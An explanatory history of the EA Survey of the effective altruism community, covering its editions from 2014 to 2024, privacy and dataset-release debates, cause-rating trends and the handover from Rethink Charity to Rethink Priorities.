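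In 2014 the team hadn't managed to get the Centre for Effective Altruism to share the survey. By 2017 the Centre was helping to distribute it, and in 2019 it was also a client. The Centre, 80,000 Hours and other organisations helped to choose the questions. The Centre also had its staff and a lawyer check how the survey handled personal data, and it provided a $1,000 prize, which one randomly chosen respondent could direct to a charity. The team received more than 100 requests for questions from across the movement and had to turn many down to keep the survey to about 20 minutes.

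Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, published the first results on 5 December, seven weeks after the survey closed.

| Edition | Closed | First results | All respondents | Valid respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | End of January 2016 | 29 July 2016 | 2,904 | 2,352 |
| 2017 | 16 June 2017 | 29 August 2017 | Unclear | 1,837 |
| 2018 | 25 May 2018 | September 2018 | 3,537 | 2,607 |
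| 2019 | 15 October 2019 | 5 December 2019 | 2,987 | 2,513 |

Responses to the 2019 survey were valid only if the respondent agreed with the basic ideas of effective altruism, accepted the description "effective altruist" at least loosely, and confirmed that their answers were sincere. Dullaghan cautioned that the rules had differed between years, which could explain some apparent trends, such as the rising average age.

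The treatment of blank answers had changed too. The 2018 post put the political left at 61%, but the total included people who skipped the question or preferred not to answer. Without them the figure was 71%, almost the same as the 72% reported for 2019. Dullaghan also seems to have swapped the 2017 and 2018 figures for the share of white respondents (89% and 78%), though he warned readers not to see a trend in them.

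Dullaghan introduced the posts as "Rethink Charity's series", and the credit line was the same as in 2018. He wrote most of them, including those on causes, careers and geography, so the main author was now a Rethink Priorities employee, although the series still belonged to the parent organisation. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Eevee, 2021), which gathered the posts on one page of the EA Forum, again called the survey "volunteer-led" in its introduction. That phrase dated from 2017 and no longer fitted a survey with a grant and professional analysts.

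The argument over privacy continued. Under the launch post, a reader called the phrase "anonymized responses" very misleading and said that data scientists in the movement didn't consider the data properly anonymous. A data scientist on the team replied that they removed names, contact details and cities, grouped countries and incomes into broad categories, and had consulted a privacy expert. Dullaghan promised another public dataset, this time without the universities people had attended. A year later, in *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), Rethink Priorities announced that it would not release one.

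## The surveys run by Rethink Priorities since 2020

Rethink Priorities became legally independent of Rethink Charity in July 2020. The last posts on the 2019 survey appeared on 6 July, and Rethink Priorities ran the next edition, which opened on 11 November. Neither organisation appears to have announced a handover. In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2020) listed the survey among its own work and said it would run the next one.

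Rethink Charity's undated web page *Our Projects* lists the survey as a past project that "is now a project of Rethink Priorities". It also lists the local groups network and the school programme as past projects. The only current project it lists is RC Forward, a donation platform for Canadians.

It's harder to tell who has paid for the survey. The 2020 announcement acknowledged support from the Centre for Effective Altruism but gave no amount, and Moss and Schmiess thanked the Centre again in their post on that year's cause ratings. The Centre also kept providing the charity prize, worth $500 in 2020 and $1,000 in 2022 and 2024. In its plan for 2021, Rethink Priorities wanted to raise $261,000 for all its research on the movement. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) put the survey team's spending in 2025 at about $355,000, or 6% of the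 organisation's total. Neither plan lists a separate budget for the EA Survey, and most of the team's projects in 2025 were private commissions.

### Moss takes the lead

Hurford became full-time co-executive director of Rethink Priorities in March 2020 and gradually left the survey to others. The last analysis under Hurford's name in the EA Forum's index of survey posts dates from June 2019. Hurford posted the 2020 launch announcement, but Moss posted six of the seven articles on the results. Gooen, who had started .impact with Hurford, joined the new charity's first board.

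Moss announced the 2022 edition too, and has worked on every edition since. Willem Sleegers and Jamie Elsey, two other researchers at Rethink Priorities, posted most of the articles on the 2022 survey and four of the six on the 2024 survey. The survey was only part of their job. Rethink Priorities (2022) reported that surveys and research on the movement took up 10% of its research time that year.

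| Survey | Opened | Closed | Respondents | First results | Cause ratings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 November 2020 | End of December 2020 | 2,166 | 20 May 2021 | 29 July 2021 |
| 2022 | 31 October 2022 | 31 December 2022 | About 3,500 | 15 May 2023 | 15 May 2024 |
| 2023 supplementary | December 2023 | 1 January 2024 (planned) | About 600 | 20 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 |
| 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 (planned) | 2,078 | 28 February 2025 | 4 December 2025 |

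The figure for 2022 is an estimate, based on a reader's remark that the 2024 edition had about 40% fewer respondents.

### The end of the public dataset

Under the 2020 edition's new privacy terms, Rethink Priorities would share all answers, including names and email addresses, with the Centre for Effective Altruism unless respondents opted out on the first page. It would also no longer release an anonymised dataset to the public.

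When a reader asked why, Moss said that preparing the file took time and that some people might avoid the survey if they thought others could identify them in the data. Moss acknowledged that a public file let the community look up things the reports left out and let outsiders check the results by repeating the analysis. But Moss argued that the second benefit had mostly disappeared, because the team had obscured so much of the data to protect people that outsiders couldn't reproduce many of the published analyses from the public version. The team could provide the first benefit without a public file by running extra analyses on request and sharing the totals.

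Moss had also considered a simulated dataset, made of invented respondents whose answers follow the same patterns as the real ones, but making one would take even longer than anonymising the real file. The team said it might reconsider the policy later.

Readers suggested statistical protection instead, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to the result of each query so that it looks nearly the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Someone asked whether it worked on datasets of fewer than 10,000 people. Size matters because the noise doesn't shrink with the group being counted. An error of three people makes little difference to a count of 1,143 men, but it makes a count of seven people in one city almost useless.

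Another reader mentioned randomised response, which protects individual answers. Each person tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and the second toss decides their answer. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 40% of all answers are "yes", about 25 percentage points come from second tosses and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. The added randomness makes this estimate less precise, and with 2,000 respondents the margin of error grows from about two points to more than four. The team could have scrambled its stored answers in the same way before releasing them, but analyses that combine several answers would have lost even more precision.

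Moss's argument is convincing about the old file, which had become a lot of work for little use. But analyses on request can't replace outside checking, because the same team does both the original calculation and the new one. A reader had checked the first edition's donation figures against the raw data, but for the editions since 2020, the only outsiders who can do that are organisations that receive the data privately.

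The policy was still in place in December 2022, when a researcher wrote in Rethink Priorities' working notes, *RP Surveys+*, that the survey data "cannot be in the public domain" and listed a simulated version as one possible substitute.

### An online supplement on donations

David Reinstein, an economist who joined Rethink Priorities in 2020, posted the last results from the 2020 survey, on donations, in October 2021. His forum post was a shortened version of Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, a web document that shows the code behind each result and has room for technical detail. Outsiders can read the code but can't run it, because it begins by loading a file marked "private".

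The supplement combined several editions to study how giving changed with age, income and time in the movement. Its models correctly predicted whether someone had given at least $1,000 in about 74% of cases, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. It analysed 2,056 respondents, fewer than the 2,166 in the demographics post, and doesn't explain the difference.

It also roughly estimated that the survey reached about 40% of the most engaged effective altruists and about 20% of Giving What We Can's members. These figures depend on estimates of how many such people exist, and the team had much less evidence for less engaged people.

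This was the survey's most detailed treatment of donations and also its last. The team dropped the donation questions after 2020 because it wanted a shorter survey that more people would finish.

### The gap in 2021 and the 2022 edition

When readers asked about a 2021 survey, Moss replied that there wouldn't be one because the 2020 edition had run at the end of the year. The average gap between editions had been about 15 months, and Moss thought 18 might be better. More frequent surveys give more data points and more precise estimates, but most answers hardly change within a year.

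The next survey opened on 31 October 2022, almost two years after the last one and later than the mid-2022 date Moss had expected. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) said it would take ten minutes or less, half as long as the main part of the 2020 edition. People who had taken the 2020 survey and shared their data with the Centre for Effective Altruism could log in and find some answers already filled in. The team later moved the closing date from 1 to 31 December.

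One reader wanted more optional questions at the end. Moss said people complained about the length even when a section was optional. In the previous edition, about half of respondents had started the optional section and a quarter had finished it. Questions that didn't fit, mostly from academics, went into a separate survey, which the team emailed to people who had signed up for it. About 900 people (60%) had signed up last time, though fewer completed it.

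Another reader complained that too many questions allowed only one answer. Moss replied that many came word for word from other organisations, and that some dated back to 2014 and had to stay the same so that results could be compared over time. Moss also defended the format, arguing that when people can tick every box, their responses don't show which answer matters most to them. Questions that allowed several answers had forced the team to abandon its planned regressions in 2014.

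The problem of sampling came up again when a reader suggested surveying the general public at random and picking out the effective altruists. Rethink Priorities had already run a representative survey of about 6,000 Americans for another purpose. Around 150 of them plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and between one and three seemed to have any real involvement. At two per 6,000, finding 500 effective altruists would take a sample of 1.5 million.

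Moss thought the EA Survey itself was the closest thing to a description of the whole community. The team could still test specific worries about it. For example, it had removed everyone who came to the 2020 survey through 80,000 Hours and found that the remaining respondents still rated 80,000 Hours as very important. This test is useful for checking the influence of one channel, but it gives little evidence about people whom no channel reached.

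### FTX and the supplementary survey

Eleven days after the 2022 survey opened, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. A separate survey about the community's reaction opened on 2 December, and the team analysed the FTX answers first because they seemed more urgent. Moss had guessed that the main results would start to appear early in 2023, but the first post came out in May of that year, four more in July and August, and the cause ratings in May 2024.

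Before the next full edition, the team ran a shorter survey to collect "timely information". Moss (2023) announced it on 15 December 2023 in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*. It covered satisfaction with the community and how the movement should divide its resources. People could skip the demographic questions if they let the team link their answers to the 2022 survey. The Centre for Effective Altruism had also requested a survey on sexual harassment and experiences related to gender, and the team ran it as a separate form, as in 2018.

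Invitations went by email to people who had agreed to receive extra surveys. One reader found theirs in the spam folder, which Moss said happened often. About 600 people took part, and many skipped some questions.

Moss (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, reported that average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after the FTX collapse. Yet the 2024 respondents remembered being less satisfied in that earlier period than they were now, so the team would have reported a recovery if it had relied on memory alone. Part of the difference may come from different people answering the two surveys, but it's still a good reason to ask people how satisfied they are at the time rather than afterward.

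The supplementary results were not published as a separate series. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, combined them with the overdue 2022 cause ratings in one post. This kept related results together, but readers had to track which numbers came from about 3,000 people and which from 600.

### The 2024 edition

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) announced the next edition, which opened on 9 December and was due to close on the 31st. The survey had 2,078 respondents. Its planned window was just over three weeks and included Christmas, while the 2022 survey had been open for two months, so some of the fall in responses may be due to timing. The movement may also have shrunk after FTX collapsed.

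In late January, Manuel Allgaier asked the team to publish sooner, even if it started with simple results such as the number of people in each country. He argued that in three to six months the figures would be partly out of date and many organisations would already have set their plans for the year. Moss expected the first posts within a couple of weeks and encouraged people who needed particular numbers to ask for them, since the team could often produce a custom analysis within a day.

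The first post came out a month later, on 28 February, and the post on geography followed in August. The cause ratings came out on 4 December, almost a year after the survey opened. An organisation that asked for its own figures could have had them months before the public did.

The 2022 announcement had raised the possibility of putting more of the results on an online dashboard and writing fewer articles, but the main results of both editions still appeared as articles on the EA Forum. The team also tried a much shorter format for readers who didn't want the full post. On 13 February 2026, Rethink Priorities' Substack newsletter published a digest by Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

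### Ten years of cause ratings

Since 2015 the survey has asked people to rate causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. The wording has changed only slightly, so ratings can be compared over time. According to Ballan, global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since each was added. By 2024 about 70% of respondents considered AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly.

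The team's accounts of the years in between are hard to reconcile. Ballan wrote that most causes peaked around 2020 and that four of them, including nuclear security, had fallen to their lowest level by 2024. The full results show such a low for only two, mental health and climate change. Jamie E and Moss had also reported a large rise for nuclear security and biosecurity between 2020 and 2022, and suggested the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as possible reasons. The later results also cite the war, but as a likely contributor to a peak in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion. Perhaps that peak belongs to the 2022 edition, which a reader could check with a public dataset.

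The smaller sample in 2024 is another reason for caution. A reader of the first results noticed that the sample had shrunk by roughly 40% and warned that a group could grow as a percentage while shrinking in number. The published tables show a similar drop, with answers to the gender question falling 41%, from 3,245 to 1,916.

The reader suspected that left-wing people had left the movement after its scandals. The team checked by using logins and email addresses to match respondents across the 2022 and 2024 surveys. About 77% of left-wing respondents from 2022 were missing in 2024, compared with 74% of centrists, so there was little sign of a left-wing exodus. But of the 228 left-wing respondents who returned and gave a political view, 61 had moved to the centre left.

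The same comparison matters for the cause ratings. Only about 730 of the roughly 3,200 people the team tried to follow answered both editions, so comparing the averages mostly means comparing different people. Highly engaged respondents rate AI risks and animal welfare higher than others do, and global poverty lower. If less engaged people had stopped answering, the average rating for AI risks would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

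Respondents' level of engagement probably didn't change, so it doesn't seem to explain the rise of AI risks. In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents worked full-time on a cause they considered impactful, compared with 11.7% of the rest. The overall figure was 28.7%, which implies that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. Jamie E and Moss gave the same share for the 2019, 2020 and 2022 editions combined. The samples may still differ in other ways.

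### Since the 2024 edition

In 2025 Moss said the team would run an "Extra EA Survey" later that year and the next full edition in 2026. Davis and colleagues mentioned neither in their account of 2025 and plans for 2026, published on 18 November 2025. They reported surveys on how people use AI chatbots, on plant-based meat and on what Americans think of effective altruism. They still offered surveys of the effective altruism community among the team's services, but the new projects they wanted to fund didn't include an edition of the EA Survey.

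Under Ballan's digest, a reader asked, "Why didn't we get a 2025 survey?" and seems to have received no answer. The confusion may come partly from the introductions to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2022* and *EA Survey 2024*, the forum pages that collect each series. Both introductions call the EA Survey an "annual survey", although the last three editions opened about two years apart.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that either planned survey has taken place. The Extra EA Survey may still have run, because the team could have emailed it only to people who had signed up, as it did after the 2020 edition. A full 2026 edition could still open before the end of the year, since the 2024 one opened on 9 December.
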